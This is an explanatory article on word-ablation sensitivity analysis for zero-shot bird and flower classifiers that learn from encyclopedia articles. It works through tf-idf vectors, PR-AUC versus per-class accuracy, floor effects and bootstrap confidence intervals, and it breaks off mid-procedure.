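# Word-ablation sensitivity analysis: finding which words a text-based zero-shot classifier relies on for unseen classes

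## Classifiers that recognise a class from a text about it

Word-ablation sensitivity analysis is a method for finding which words an image classifier relies on when it recognises a class of object from a written description. Most image classifiers learn a class from labelled photographs of it. The classifiers discussed here can also recognise a class they saw no photographs of in training, if they are given a text about it, such as its Wikipedia article. The analysis removes one word from that text and, without retraining the classifier, measures how much worse it does on the class. Researchers treat the words whose removal lowers performance most as the ones the classifier relies on.

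Classifiers that recognise a class from a text about it are useful for classes such as the bobolink, a small blackbird of the Americas. Elhoseiny, Saleh and Elgammal (2013) pointed out in *Write a Classifier* that bird encyclopedias contain several good descriptions of it, while the web offered only a few photographs. There are more than 10,000 living bird species, and labelling photographs of the rarer ones takes an expert.

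Suppose a research group has labelled photographs of 160 bird species, but none of the bobolink. The 160 species are seen classes, and the bobolink is an unseen class, for which the classifier has only a text description. Zero-shot learning means training on the seen classes and then recognising images of the unseen ones. The "zero" is the number of labelled bobolink photographs. Photographs of other birds can train a network to recognise a black breast or a thick bill, but they don't show which of these features go with the name "bobolink", so a description has to provide that information. The description must have the same form for every class, because the network learns how descriptions relate to images from the seen classes and then applies this to a new description.

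It is hard to keep a class truly unseen, because the image half of these systems usually starts from a network that someone else trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, checked the standard benchmarks and found that one of the 50 supposedly unseen birds, the indigo bunting, was among those 1,000 classes. In a popular animal dataset, six of the ten unseen classes were too. Every method they tested did better on the overlapping classes than on the rest, so they drew up new splits without the overlap.

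### Attributes and articles

Most early work linked seen and unseen classes through attributes, which are properties that people choose and name, such as "has a red crown", with a recorded value for each class. The standard bird dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds, has 312 attributes for its 200 species. An attribute list contains little noise because experts pick the entries, but it takes a lot of work to make and grows with the number of classes it has to tell apart. Some facts are also hard to express as attributes. *Large-Scale Zero-Shot Image Classification from Rich and Diverse Textual Descriptions* (Bujwid and Sullivan, 2021) gives the example of zebras, whose stripes are brown and white at birth. Other classifiers use a class document, which is a text that describes one class. Encyclopedias already contain such texts for a great many classes, and nobody has to decide in advance which properties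 matter, but the texts include irrelevant material. *Visual-Semantic Decomposition and Partial Alignment for Document-based Zero-Shot Learning* (Qu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) notes that its documents, which are about 500 words long, cover sound and diet as well as shape and colour. Each attribute has a known meaning and was chosen by a person as worth recording, which can't be assumed of every word in an article.

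A class name is even easier to obtain than an article, but it does poorly on its own. Bujwid and Sullivan matched ImageNet classes to their Wikipedia articles and gave the same model first the names and then the articles. On 500 unseen classes, the share of images whose true class was among the model's five best guesses rose from 38.63% to 50.50%. In a separate comparison, whole articles did better than their opening paragraphs. Names can be worthless for closely related classes. In *Tell and Predict*, Elhoseiny, Elgammal and Saleh (2015) tried methods that represent a bird species only by its name, and the results were as low as random guessing. They observed that general-purpose language models of the time lacked many species names and placed the others close together because they occur in similar contexts. The body of the article therefore contributes something, but these comparisons don't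 show which part of it matters.

*Write a Classifier* was the first to use whole documents, and it describes itself as the first work to predict a classifier from text alone. It collected one article for each of the 200 birds and 102 flowers. From the seen classes, it learned a matrix that scores how well a text matches an image. For a new class, it then solved for a classifier that agreed with this matrix and put the photographs of seen classes on the "no" side. Given one image of an unseen bird and one of some other bird, the predicted classifier ranked the right one higher about 62% of the time, modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

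### From an article to a score

Before a network can use an article, the article has to become a list of numbers. The early systems used a tf-idf vector, written t here, which has one entry for each word in the vocabulary. The name stands for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". In its simplest form, the entry for a word is the number of times the word occurs in this article, multiplied by the logarithm of N/n, where N is the number of articles in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Here is a vocabulary of four words with invented counts for the bobolink and a collection of 200 articles:

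| Word | Times in the bobolink's article | Articles containing it | log₁₀(200/n) | tf-idf entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 6 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| black | 4 | 100 | 0.30 | 1.2 |
| rice | 2 | 4 | 1.70 | 3.4 |
| crimson | 0 | 20 | 1.00 | 0 |

The bobolink's vector is t = (0, 1.2, 3.4, 0). The entry for "bird" is 0 because every article contains the word, and the entry for "crimson" is 0 because this article doesn't. "Rice" has the largest value, although it concerns the bird's diet. A high tf-idf value means that a word is distinctive of one article within the collection, but it doesn't show that the word describes anything visible. Word order is also lost, so "a black back and a white belly" has the same vector as "a white back and a black belly".

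Ba, Swersky and colleagues (2015) introduced word ablation for these classifiers in *Predicting Deep Zero-Shot Convolutional Neural Networks using Textual Descriptions*. They used vectors of 9,763 entries, one per word. The bird articles averaged around 400 words, so nearly all the entries for any one species are zero. Elhoseiny and colleagues had compressed their vectors from 7,086 entries to 200, which blends many words into each number.

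Their scoring rule is easiest to understand as a change to an ordinary linear classifier. Such a classifier holds a weight vector w for each class and scores an image by the dot product of w with the image's features: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Normally w comes from labelled photographs of the class, and for the bobolink there are none. The remedy is to compute w from the text. A text network f turns the tf-idf vector into a weight vector, an image network g turns the image x into a list of the same length, and

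score of image x for the class = w · g(x), where w = f(t).

Suppose f turns the bobolink's article into w = (2, −1, 0.5). An image with g(x) = (1, 0.5, 2) then scores 2 − 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, and an image with g(x) = (−0.5, 1, 1) scores −1 − 1 + 0.5 = −1.5. In the real system, w and g(x) had 50 entries each. Training adjusts f and g together on the seen classes, so that an image scores high with its own class's article and low with the others. After that, a new article is enough to produce a new w. The article affects the scores only through w, so changing the bobolink's article can change every image's bobolink score but leaves the scores for all other species unchanged.

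### CLIP and a weaker sense of "unseen"

Current CLIP-type models follow nearly the same rule. CLIP is a family of models that score how well any text matches any image. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the original models, which were trained at OpenAI on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pairs to adjust a text network and an image network, to raise the similarity of the true pairs and lower that of the mismatched ones. The similarity is again a dot product, after scaling both vectors to length one. To build a classifier, a user gives the text network a name or description of each class and uses the output as w. The network takes the text as a sequence of words and word fragments, so their order can matter.

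CLIP and document-based classifiers differ most in their training data. Radford and colleagues assembled CLIP's by searching for texts containing any of 500,000 queries. The queries included every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, the titles of its more popular articles, and all the entries of WordNet, the dictionary from which ImageNet takes its classes. CLIP's training therefore covered most benchmark class names, often with matching photographs, and very likely included "bobolink". A document-based classifier trained on 160 species has had no such training on the name of the 161st.

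This prior exposure affects accuracy. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts occurred in the training data of CLIP and similar models. Each tenfold increase in a concept's count raised accuracy by roughly the same amount. The pattern persisted after they removed the 50 million samples most similar to the test images from a training set. They also built a test of 290 rare concepts, such as the tropical kingbird, on which CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. However, individual classes can differ greatly from the average trend. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) reports that 29 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes occur fewer than ten times in a training set of 15 million pairs, yet a CLIP model trained on that set reached at least 50% accuracy on 12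 of them. Two classes had no matching captions, though the count may have missed some, and the model recognised 48% and 20% of their images. CLIP can evidently recognise a class after very few examples. But it saw many examples of most classes, and for those "unseen" means only that it wasn't trained on the benchmark's own labelled images.

### Measuring how well a class does

Testing whether a classifier does worse without a word requires a measure of how well it recognises a single class. Yes-or-no accuracy is a bad choice. If 30 of 2,500 test images show bobolinks, a classifier that always answers "not a bobolink" is right 98.8% of the time. Elhoseiny and colleagues rejected yes-or-no accuracy for this reason in *Write a Classifier*.

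A better way is to rank all test images by their bobolink score and see how near the top the bobolinks come. Take six images, two of which show bobolinks:

| Rank | Bird in the image | Bobolink score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bobolink | 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| 2 | bronzed cowbird | 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 3 | bobolink | 1.1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 4 | fish crow | 0.3 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 5 | cardinal | −0.2 | 0.40 | 1 |
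| 6 | white pelican | −1.5 | 0.33 | 1 |

Precision at a given rank is the share of images down to that rank that are bobolinks. Recall is the share of all bobolink images found by that rank. The PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall. A ranking with every bobolink at the top has a PR-AUC of 1. A random ranking of a large test set has a PR-AUC close to the share of bobolinks in the set, about 0.012 for 30 images in 2,500, so even a low figure such as the 0.10 that Ba and colleagues report for unseen birds can be well above chance. For the six images here, joining the points with straight lines and starting the curve at a precision of 1 gives an area of about 0.79. Ba and colleagues treat "average precision" as another name for PR-AUC, but it is commonly calculated as the mean of the precision values at the ranks where a bobolink appears. That gives (1.00 + 0.67)/2,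 or about 0.83, so the two measures can differ a little on short lists.

Per-class accuracy is the share of a class's images for which that class scores higher than every other candidate class. Unlike PR-AUC, which compares different images under one article, it compares different articles for one image. Suppose the first bobolink image scores 2.5 with the bobolink's article and at most 1.9 with any other species' article, so it counts as correct. The second scores 1.1 with the bobolink's article and 1.6 with the bronzed cowbird's, so it counts as an error. The bobolink's per-class accuracy over these two images is 50%. Xian and colleagues recommend averaging this figure over classes, so that species with many photographs don't dominate the result.

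### Which words?

The bobolink's article is hundreds of words long. It describes the bird's appearance, but also mentions that the bird migrates in flocks, feeds on rice, and is the only member of its genus, and that farmers in some areas consider it a pest. The text network condenses the whole article into 50 unlabelled numbers. Its first layer has 300 weights for each word in the vocabulary, close to three million in total, and later layers mix their effects, so no single weight shows how much "rice" counts towards the bobolink class. A good PR-AUC would show that the article as a whole is useful to the classifier, but not which words the classifier uses or whether a birdwatcher would pick the same ones.

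## Removing one word at a time from an encyclopedia article

Ba and colleagues describe word ablation in a few paragraphs near the end of a paper that is mostly about building the classifier.

### The classifier

Ba and colleagues reused the bird articles that Elhoseiny and colleagues had collected. Some articles are much longer than others, so Ba and colleagues based the tf-idf vectors on the logarithm of the word counts. That way, a word occurring eight times doesn't count eight times as much as a word occurring once.

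The photographs came from the 2010 version of Caltech-UCSD Birds, which has 6,033 images, around 30 per species. A random split gave 160 seen species and 40 unseen ones. Training used about 3,600 photographs of seen species. The test set of about 2,500 images contained the remaining photographs of seen species and the photographs of unseen species.

For the images, Ba and colleagues used VGG-19, a 19-layer network already trained on ImageNet, and left its weights unchanged. They cropped each photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, ran it through VGG-19, and kept the 4,096 outputs of one of its last layers. A small image network then reduced these to 300 numbers and then to 50. The text network has the shape p-300-50, where p is the vocabulary size. It reduces 9,763 input numbers to 300 and then to the 50 that form the weight vector w. Between the layers, the network replaces every negative number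 with zero, so the effect of one word can depend on which other words the article contains.

Each training step took 200 photographs and scored them against the articles of the species they showed. In one version of the training, the penalty for an image and an article with score s was

max(0, 1 − I · s),

where I is +1 if the article describes the bird in the image and −1 if it doesn't. A matching pair has no penalty once its score reaches 1, and a mismatched pair has none once its score falls to −1. This is called a hinge loss. Ba and colleagues also tried two other training objectives, and they built versions in which the text predicts small image filters as well as w. For the word ablation they used the plain version described here, which took one to two hours to train on a single graphics card.

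### The procedure

A(t) is the PR-AUC of a class when its document has the tf-idf vector t. The procedure for one unseen class is as follows.

1. Compute w = f(t), score every test image as w · g(x), rank the images by score, and record A(t).
2. Pick a word that occurs in the article and set its entry in t to 0. Call the new vector t′.
3. Rescale the vector to its old length: t″ = t′ × ‖t‖ / ‖t′‖. Here ‖t‖ is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
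4. Compute w″ = f(t″), score and rank all the test images again, and record A(t″).
5. The sensitivity of the word is A(t) − A(t″). Put the word back and repeat steps 2 to 4 with the next one.
6. List the five words with the largest sensitivities.

Ba and colleagues added step 3 to keep the network's total input the same before and after the deletion. Otherwise, part of the drop could come from a weaker input rather than from the missing word. The drawback is that every remaining word becomes a little stronger.

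The four-word bobolink vector (0, 1.2, 3.4, 0) from the previous section shows the arithmetic. Its norm is √(1.2² + 3.4²) = 3.61. The new ranks in this table are invented, and the PR-AUC follows from them:

| Word removed | Vector after step 2 | Multiply by | Vector after step 3 | Ranks of the two bobolinks | PR-AUC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 1.2, 3.4, 0) | – | – | 1 and 3 | 0.79 | – |
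| black | (0, 0, 3.4, 0) | 1.06 | (0, 0, 3.61, 0) | 1 and 4 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| rice | (0, 1.2, 0, 0) | 3.00 | (0, 3.61, 0, 0) | 1 and 2 | 1.00 | −0.21 |

In this example the classifier relies on "black", because removing it pushes one bobolink down the ranking. "Rice" has a negative sensitivity, which means the classifier does better without it. A list of the five largest drops leaves such words out, so it can't show which parts of an article mislead the classifier. The multiplier for "rice" is as large as 3 because the vocabulary is tiny. In an article with 200 distinct words of equal weight, removing one of them requires a multiplier of only 1.0025.

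Deleting "bird" or "crimson" changes nothing because their entries are already 0, so neither word is in the table. The procedure can only find words that distinguish some articles from others.

Setting an entry to 0 removes every occurrence of the word at once, whatever it refers to. This matters especially for colour words. In *ZEST*, Paz-Argaman, Atzmon and colleagues (2020) found a sentence about red foxes that raid pelican colonies and another about hummingbirds that prefer red flowers. In a tf-idf vector, these uses of "red" add to the same entry as "red" in a description of a bird's red crown.

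The procedure also needs labelled photographs of the unseen class to compute the PR-AUC scores it compares, although the classifier itself can work without them. Researchers can run the test on a benchmark, where they have held back the labels of the unseen classes, but not on a species that nobody has photographed.

### Why the test is cheap

Deleting a word changes only the classifier's text input, so VGG-19 and the image network have to process each photograph only once. The 50 numbers they produce for each photograph can be stored and reused. Testing each deletion then takes one pass through the text network and one dot product per photograph.

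The text network needs about 9,763 × 300 + 300 × 50 = 2.94 million multiplications per pass. The dot products for 2,500 images add 2,500 × 50 = 125,000. If a 400-word article contains 200 distinct words, removing each in turn takes roughly 600 million multiplications, which a graphics card can do in well under a second. Testing all 40 unseen species would take less than a minute.

Retraining the classifier without each word would be far slower, taking 200 to 400 hours for 200 words at one to two hours per run. It would also measure whether a classifier could learn to manage without the word. Ablation with a fixed classifier measures how much this classifier depends on the word.

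### The words it found

The paper's main figure shows the five most sensitive words for each of three unseen bird species, with a dashed line marking the PR-AUC of the full article. An appendix adds more birds and some flowers from the Oxford Flower dataset, which has 102 classes, 20 of them unseen in this experiment. Ba and colleagues highlight the words "tanager", "purplish" and "variable".

"Purplish" is the kind of word one hopes to find, because it describes something visible in a photo. The tf-idf vector doesn't show what was purplish, but the word could refer to plumage.

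The word "tanager" names a type of bird but doesn't describe its appearance. It can still help the classifier if another tanager is among the seen classes, because training links the word to photographs of that species, and an unseen tanager probably looks similar. Ba and colleagues chose the unseen species at random, so any given relative of an unseen bird had about a four-in-five chance of being a seen class.

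Later experiments support the idea that these classifiers depend heavily on relatives. Elhoseiny, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Link the head to the "beak"*, tested a classifier on two splits of the bird dataset. In the easy split, every unseen species had a close relative among the seen ones, so the classifier might train on one albatross and be tested on another. In the hard split, the albatrosses were either all seen or all unseen. The classifier named 37.2% of the test images correctly in the easy split and 9.7% in the hard one. Bujwid and Sullivan saw the same pattern on a larger scale with ImageNet, where accuracy on unseen animals dropped sharply when they removed all animals from the training set.

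Paz-Argaman and colleagues came closer to showing what non-visual text contributes. Two people marked the sentences in the bird articles that describe something visible, which made up only 11.9% of the total. The researchers then gave an existing classifier these sentences instead of the full articles. Accuracy rose from 10.3% to 21.8% in the hard split but fell from 43.7% to 36.0% in the easy split. They attribute the fall to losing text that reveals which species are alike, such as habitat descriptions, since birds that look similar often share a habitat. When they added back information about which full articles resembled each other, accuracy in the easy split rose to 47.3%.

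So a word can be useful without describing anything visible, provided that the classifier has seen photographs of a related species. "Tanager" is therefore not a mistake of the method, although a reader learns little from it about what an unseen bird looks like.

"Variable" is harder to explain because it neither names a type of bird nor describes a particular feature. Ba and colleagues suggest that such words rank high "perhaps due to their rarity in the corpus". Rarity could have this effect in two ways. The first is through the tf-idf value. With 200 articles, a word found in only one has a logarithmic factor of 2.30, compared with 0.30 for a word found in 100. If both words appear the same number of times in an article, the rare word's input value is more than seven times as large, so deleting it makes a bigger change.

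The second has to do with training. If a word occurs in none of the 160 seen articles, its input is 0 at every training step. The training procedure changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the input it receives, so the 300 weights for this word keep their random starting values. When the word appears in an unseen article, these weights add noise to the network, so deleting the word can shift the ranking up or down for reasons unrelated to birds.

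Either effect could account for "variable", but Ba and colleagues don't report how many articles contain the word or whether rare words have larger sensitivities in general. Their explanation is a guess, which could easily be tested by plotting each word's sensitivity against the number of articles that contain it. In *Less is more*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2016) ranked words by learned weights instead and also found top words with no clear meaning, which they suspected came from a bias in their collection of documents.

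### "Pseudo-attributes"

Ba and colleagues call the sensitive words for a class its "pseudo-attributes". The name reflects their aim of replacing attribute lists that people had to write by hand. Word ablation generates such a list automatically from the trained classifier and the article, with almost no extra work.

These words play a similar role to attributes, but a pseudo-attribute is a single word taken out of its sentence, and nobody fixed its meaning in advance. A reader who sees "purplish" on a list can't tell which part of the bird is purplish, and the word may even come from a sentence describing the bird as less purplish than its relatives. Each list also applies to only one class, so another bird may still be purplish even if the word is missing from its top five. Its article may use a different word, or the classifier may recognise it by something else.

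This may be why Ba and colleagues say only that the words with the largest drops are the most important "approximately speaking". They use the phrase in both the text and the figure caption, without explaining what is approximate. The list includes the word "variable", which would be enough to justify the qualification.

They also suggested using the lists to infer attributes for each class and then training a second classifier on those attributes, which might improve accuracy. They left this for future work, so the paper doesn't test whether the pseudo-attributes can replace real ones.

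In a second test in the same figure, Ba and colleagues computed w from the full article for each of the three species and found the test images with the highest scores. The best matches from all species showed birds physically very similar to the one described. The researchers concluded that the articles carry information about appearance and that the classifier can use it. This is good evidence about the article as a whole, at least for the species shown, but it can't show which words are responsible, because the word "tanager" could lead the classifier to similar-looking birds just as well as a description of their feathers could.

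### How good was the classifier?

The results were strong for 2015. With the same image and text features as *Write a Classifier*, Ba and colleagues' network ranked an unseen bird above another bird 69% of the time, up from 62%. With VGG-19 image features, it reached 82%. The better image features therefore account for more of the gain than the new text network, but an older method got only 66% with the VGG-19 features.

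The PR-AUC results were less impressive. The average was about 0.10 for unseen birds, against 0.41 for new photographs of seen birds, and 0.07 for unseen flowers, against 0.65 for seen ones. The classifier named the species of an unseen bird correctly about 10% of the time, and Ba and colleagues acknowledged that some attribute-based methods did better. Five years later, Paz-Argaman and colleagues reported 48.6% on the easy split, but they used longer articles and a different set of unseen birds.

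The low scores also limit what the word lists can show. Even if removing a word reduced the classifier to guessing, the PR-AUC of an average unseen bird would drop by only about 0.09. And the lists describe a classifier that hadn't learned the task very well, so a better one might rely on other words in the same article.

### What the study left out

The paper gives examples of sensitive words but doesn't report how many of the top words for the 40 unseen birds describe appearance, how many name a type of bird, and how many are like "variable". Three birds in the main figure and some more in the appendix can show that each kind of word occurs, but not which kind is typical. The procedure needs little computing time, so that can't have been the obstacle to a full count.

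The word sensitivities also have no error bars. A network retrained from different random starting weights might produce a different top five, especially if some words still have their starting weights. Five more training runs would have taken five to ten hours. Bujwid and Sullivan did repeat training for their ImageNet accuracy figures, and their best result with articles varied by only about 0.33 percentage points between runs. How much the sensitivity of "purplish" varies between runs is unknown.

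The study also lacks a comparison with randomly chosen words. Out of 200 words, five will always have the largest drops, even if every drop is due to chance. Comparing their drops with those of random words of similar tf-idf value could show whether the top five stand out. Another check would be to choose the top words on half of the test photographs and measure their sensitivity on the other half, where words chosen by luck would tend to show smaller drops.

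Ba and colleagues removed only one word at a time, so a word with low sensitivity may be one the classifier ignores, or one it uses but can do without because another word provides similar information. Removing pairs of words could help distinguish these cases. An article with 200 distinct words has 19,900 pairs, and testing them all would take about 60 billion multiplications, which is a small computation for a graphics card.

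### Has anyone repeated it?

No later study seems to repeat the procedure on class documents, removing one word at a time and measuring the result for each unseen class. Later researchers used other methods to study which parts of a text matter. *Less is more* and *Link the head to the "beak"* ranked words by the weights the classifier had learned. Paz-Argaman and colleagues worked with whole sentences.

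Others now remove irrelevant text before training. Qu and colleagues kept only the relevant sections of bird documents from the website AllAboutBirds. For species with little coverage, such as the nighthawk, they had a language model write additional text, prompting it for shape, colour, appearance and habitat. An ablation on these documents would find fewer irrelevant words, but some of the words it found would come from the language model rather than an encyclopedia. Current work also reports results differently. *MADS* (2025), another system that learns from class documents, is scored by the average of its per-class accuracies. Repeating the 2015 experiment on such a system would therefore change the documents, the network and probably the measure.

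The methods most similar to this procedure are now found outside document-based classification. *Which Words Matter Most in Zero-Shot Prompts?* (2025) changes single words in instructions to language models, such as "Say the word green", and looks at how the output changes. It ranks the words for classification and translation tasks on several models and lists only those that pass a statistical significance test, which the bird study didn't have. Researchers working with CLIP have mostly removed many words at once. *Investigating the Role of Attribute Context in Vision-Language Models for Object Recognition* (2023) removes all the adjectives or all the class names, and *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) reports that accuracy on ImageNet falls from 59.5% to 15.5% without class names.

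## How the choice of performance measure changes a word's score

Ba and colleagues scored each word by how far PR-AUC fell when they removed it, whereas studies of current zero-shot classifiers mostly report accuracy. A word that looks essential by one measure can look irrelevant by the other.

### A worked example

Suppose a test set has six images, two of which show bobolinks. The table gives each image's bobolink score with the full article, with word A removed, and with word B removed. For each bobolink image, it also gives the highest score from any other species' article.

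| Bird in the image | Full article | Without A | Without B | Best rival article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bobolink | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| other | 4.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | – |
| bobolink | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| other | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.4 | – |
| other | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | – |
| other | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | – |

With the full article, the bobolinks rank first and third, so average precision is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. Both also score higher with their own article than with any other (5.0 against 4.2, and 4.0 against 3.5), so per-class accuracy is 2 out of 2.

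Removing A lowers every image's score with the bobolink article by 1.0, so the order of the images stays the same and average precision stays at 0.83. But the two bobolinks now score only 4.0 and 3.0 with their own article, below the 4.2 and 3.5 they score with rival articles, so accuracy falls to 0 out of 2.

Removing B doesn't change the bobolinks' scores, but it raises the scores of two other birds. The bobolinks now rank second and fourth, so average precision falls to (1/2 + 2/4)/2 = 0.50. Accuracy is still 2 out of 2 because the bobolinks' margins over the competing classes are the same as before.

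So B matters and A doesn't if we want to know whether the classifier can use the article to pick bobolinks out of a pile of bird photographs. The reverse is true if we want to know whether it will give a photograph of a bobolink the right name.

An even shift like the one from A can easily happen in practice. Removing a word changes the weight vector w by some amount d, which changes each image's score by d · g(x). The test images all show birds, so their feature lists g(x) probably have a lot in common, and the common part shifts all the scores by the same amount. This doesn't change the ranking of images under one article, but it can make that article score below the articles for other classes.

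Accuracy also depends on which other species are candidates. If the article that scored 4.2 weren't a candidate and the next best scored 3.8, the classifier would still name the first bobolink correctly without A. The same word in the same article can therefore have a different sensitivity with 40 candidate species than with 200. PR-AUC depends on which other birds are in the test photographs, not on the candidates.

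### When accuracy has no room to fall

The two measures also disagreed about the classifiers in the 2015 study. Ba and colleagues trained the same network with three objectives and tested each version on the unseen birds, with all 200 species as candidates:

| Training objective | PR-AUC | Correct species ranked first | Correct species in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.103 | 1% | 17.6% |
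| Hinge loss | 0.10 | 0.6% | 18.2% |
| Euclidean distance | 0.076 | 12% | 42.8% |

Cross-entropy penalises a low probability for the right yes-or-no answer, and the Euclidean version pulls w and g(x) together for matching pairs. The version with the highest PR-AUC named 1% of unseen birds correctly, barely better than the 0.5% expected from guessing, while the version with the lowest PR-AUC named 12% correctly.

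The cross-entropy classifier had clearly learned something, since guessing would put the right species in the top five only 2.5% of the time. A likely reason for its low accuracy is that training taught it to give high scores to the articles of seen species, which then outranked the articles of unseen species.

Word ablation can measure almost nothing when accuracy is 1%. The 40 unseen species had about 1,200 photographs in total, so the classifier named about 12 correctly, and at least 28 species must have had no correct answers. For those species, deleting a word could not lower accuracy. This floor effect would give every word a sensitivity of zero or less, however much the classifier relied on it.

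PR-AUC also has a floor, the share of positives (images that show the class), but the average score was further above it. For an unseen bird, the floor was about 0.012 and the average PR-AUC was 0.10.

The floor is higher for classes with more photographs. The Oxford Flower dataset has between 40 and 260 photographs per class. With a test set of roughly 2,900 images, a random ranking would give a PR-AUC of about 0.014 for the smallest class and 0.09 for the largest. A drop of 0.02 is impossible for the smallest class if its PR-AUC is 0.03, but could be a minor change for the largest. Dividing each drop by the difference between the full article's PR-AUC and the floor makes the classes easier to compare.

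The closest test of how the measure affects importance scores comes from outside image recognition. Janitza, Strobl and Boulesteix (2013), in *An AUC-based permutation variable importance measure for random forests*, studied random forests, which are classifiers that combine many decision trees. To score an input variable, they shuffled its values across cases and measured how much worse the classifier did, once by error rate and once by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

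Their simulated data had 15 variables related to the class and 50 that were noise. When the two classes were equally common, the error-rate and ROC-AUC scores separated the related variables from the noise about equally well. With 500 cases, only 1% of them in the rare class, the error-rate scores did no better than chance, while the ROC-AUC scores still worked. One reason was a floor effect, because the classifier got most of the rare cases wrong both before and after the shuffling.

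Janitza and colleagues also calculated the error rate on the rare class alone, which is the counterpart of per-class accuracy, and ROC-AUC still did better. This supports using a ranking measure when a classifier is weak. They didn't test PR-AUC, so the result doesn't show that it is the best ranking measure.

### Changes near the top of the ranking

Ba and colleagues reported both ROC-AUC and PR-AUC for their classifier but used only PR-AUC to score the words. They cited earlier work that found PR-AUC the better measure when positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that this common reason is mistaken. They show that the two measures differ in how much weight they give to errors in different parts of the ranking.

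They consider a positive image ranked just below a negative one and ask what happens if the two trade places. ROC-AUC improves by the same amount wherever the pair is, but PR-AUC improves more if the pair is near the top. The same holds in reverse when the removal of a word makes the ranking worse. Suppose there are 30 bobolinks in 2,500 images:

- If a bobolink drops from rank 1 to rank 2, the precision at its rank falls from 1 to 0.5. Average precision falls by 0.5/30, or about 0.017.
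- If the tenth bobolink drops from rank 100 to rank 101, the precision there falls from 0.100 to 0.099. Average precision falls by about 0.00003.

The first change affects PR-AUC about 500 times as much as the second, although each reverses the order of just one bobolink and one other bird. When sensitivity is measured by PR-AUC, the most sensitive words are therefore mainly those that affect a few top-scoring images. Those images are likely to show the bobolink's closest lookalikes, so a word that separates it from the bronzed cowbird can score high, while one that separates it from pelicans scores near zero.

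Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, favour precision because it directly gives the share of correct answers among the images a classifier picks out. That is a good reason to use PR-AUC if the classifier's job is to find bobolinks in a large collection. If the aim is to learn which words carry any information about the bird, ROC-AUC is more suitable because it gives more credit to words that improve the ranking below the top. A study can report both measures because they can be calculated from the same stored scores.

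A word's sensitivity also depends on whether a study uses average precision or, like Ba and colleagues, the area under the precision-recall curve with its points joined by straight lines. The difference can be large with only two positives. In the example, removing B lowers average precision by 0.33 but lowers the area by 0.46, from 0.79 to 0.33. This area calculation connects every point on the curve, including the one for the top-ranked image, where precision is 0 after the removal. With 30 positives, treating this first point differently can still change the area by up to 0.017.

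Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, compared ten programs that calculate PR-AUC. For one classifier of immune cells, they got six different values, from 0.416 to 0.684. Much of the disagreement came from how the programs treat tied scores. Ties are rare in the classifiers discussed here because the scores can take almost any value. Still, a word's sensitivity is only meaningful if the same program calculated the PR-AUC with and without that word.

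### Thirty photographs

A fixed classifier always gives the same drop for the same word and test images, but other photographs of the species might give a different drop.

Boyd, Eng and Page (2013), in *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve*, tested ways of putting a confidence interval around a PR-AUC. One of the two they recommend first converts the PR-AUC, θ, to a log-odds value, then adds and subtracts a margin, and finally converts both ends back:

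ln(θ / (1 − θ)) ± 1.96 / √(nθ(1 − θ)),

where n is the number of positives. The total number of images doesn't appear in the formula, so adding thousands of photographs of other birds wouldn't narrow the interval. For a PR-AUC of 0.10 and 30 bobolinks, the 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.27.

Accuracy is no more certain. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, describes a classifier that finds 88% of 30 positives, and a good 95% interval for that rate runs from 72% to 96%. With 30 photographs, accuracy moves in steps of 3.3 percentage points, so a word whose removal changes one answer gets the same score whether or not that answer was a close call.

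These intervals are for a single measurement, but a sensitivity is the difference between two measurements on the same photographs. If the 30 bobolinks happen to be unusually easy to recognise, PR-AUC will be high both with and without the word, and subtracting one value from the other removes much of this effect. An interval for the difference can therefore be much narrower, but it has to come from the paired scores.

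A bootstrap can provide a 95% interval for the change in PR-AUC when a word is removed. Each round draws 30 bobolink images at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and draws the other birds in the same way. It then calculates the sample's PR-AUC with and without the word and records the difference. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the differences is the interval. The classifier doesn't have to run again, because all the scores already exist.

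Boyd and colleagues recommend drawing positives and negatives separately like this, but they found that bootstrap intervals for PR-AUC are too narrow when there are few positives. They didn't test intervals for differences, which may have the same problem. When accuracy is near zero, the bootstrap can fail completely. If the classifier gets 0 of 30 photographs right, every resample also gives 0, so the interval has zero width, even though the true accuracy could be as high as 11% by the formula behind Anglin's example. Anglin's remedy is to add one invented success and one invented failure to the data before resampling.

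### Why the top five look too important

Selecting the words with the largest drops makes the uncertainty worse. Suppose an article has 200 distinct words, none of which matters, and each measured drop has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. If these errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the largest drop will be about 0.027 on average, and the top five will average about 0.023. With a PR-AUC of 0.10, each of these five words would seem to account for around a quarter of the classifier's performance, even though their drops would average zero on new photographs.

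Real words can matter, but the same selection exaggerates their drops too, because a word is more likely to reach the top five if luck has added to its drop. A study could correct for this as follows:

1. Split the photographs into two halves with 15 bobolinks each.
2. Find the five words with the largest drops on the first half.
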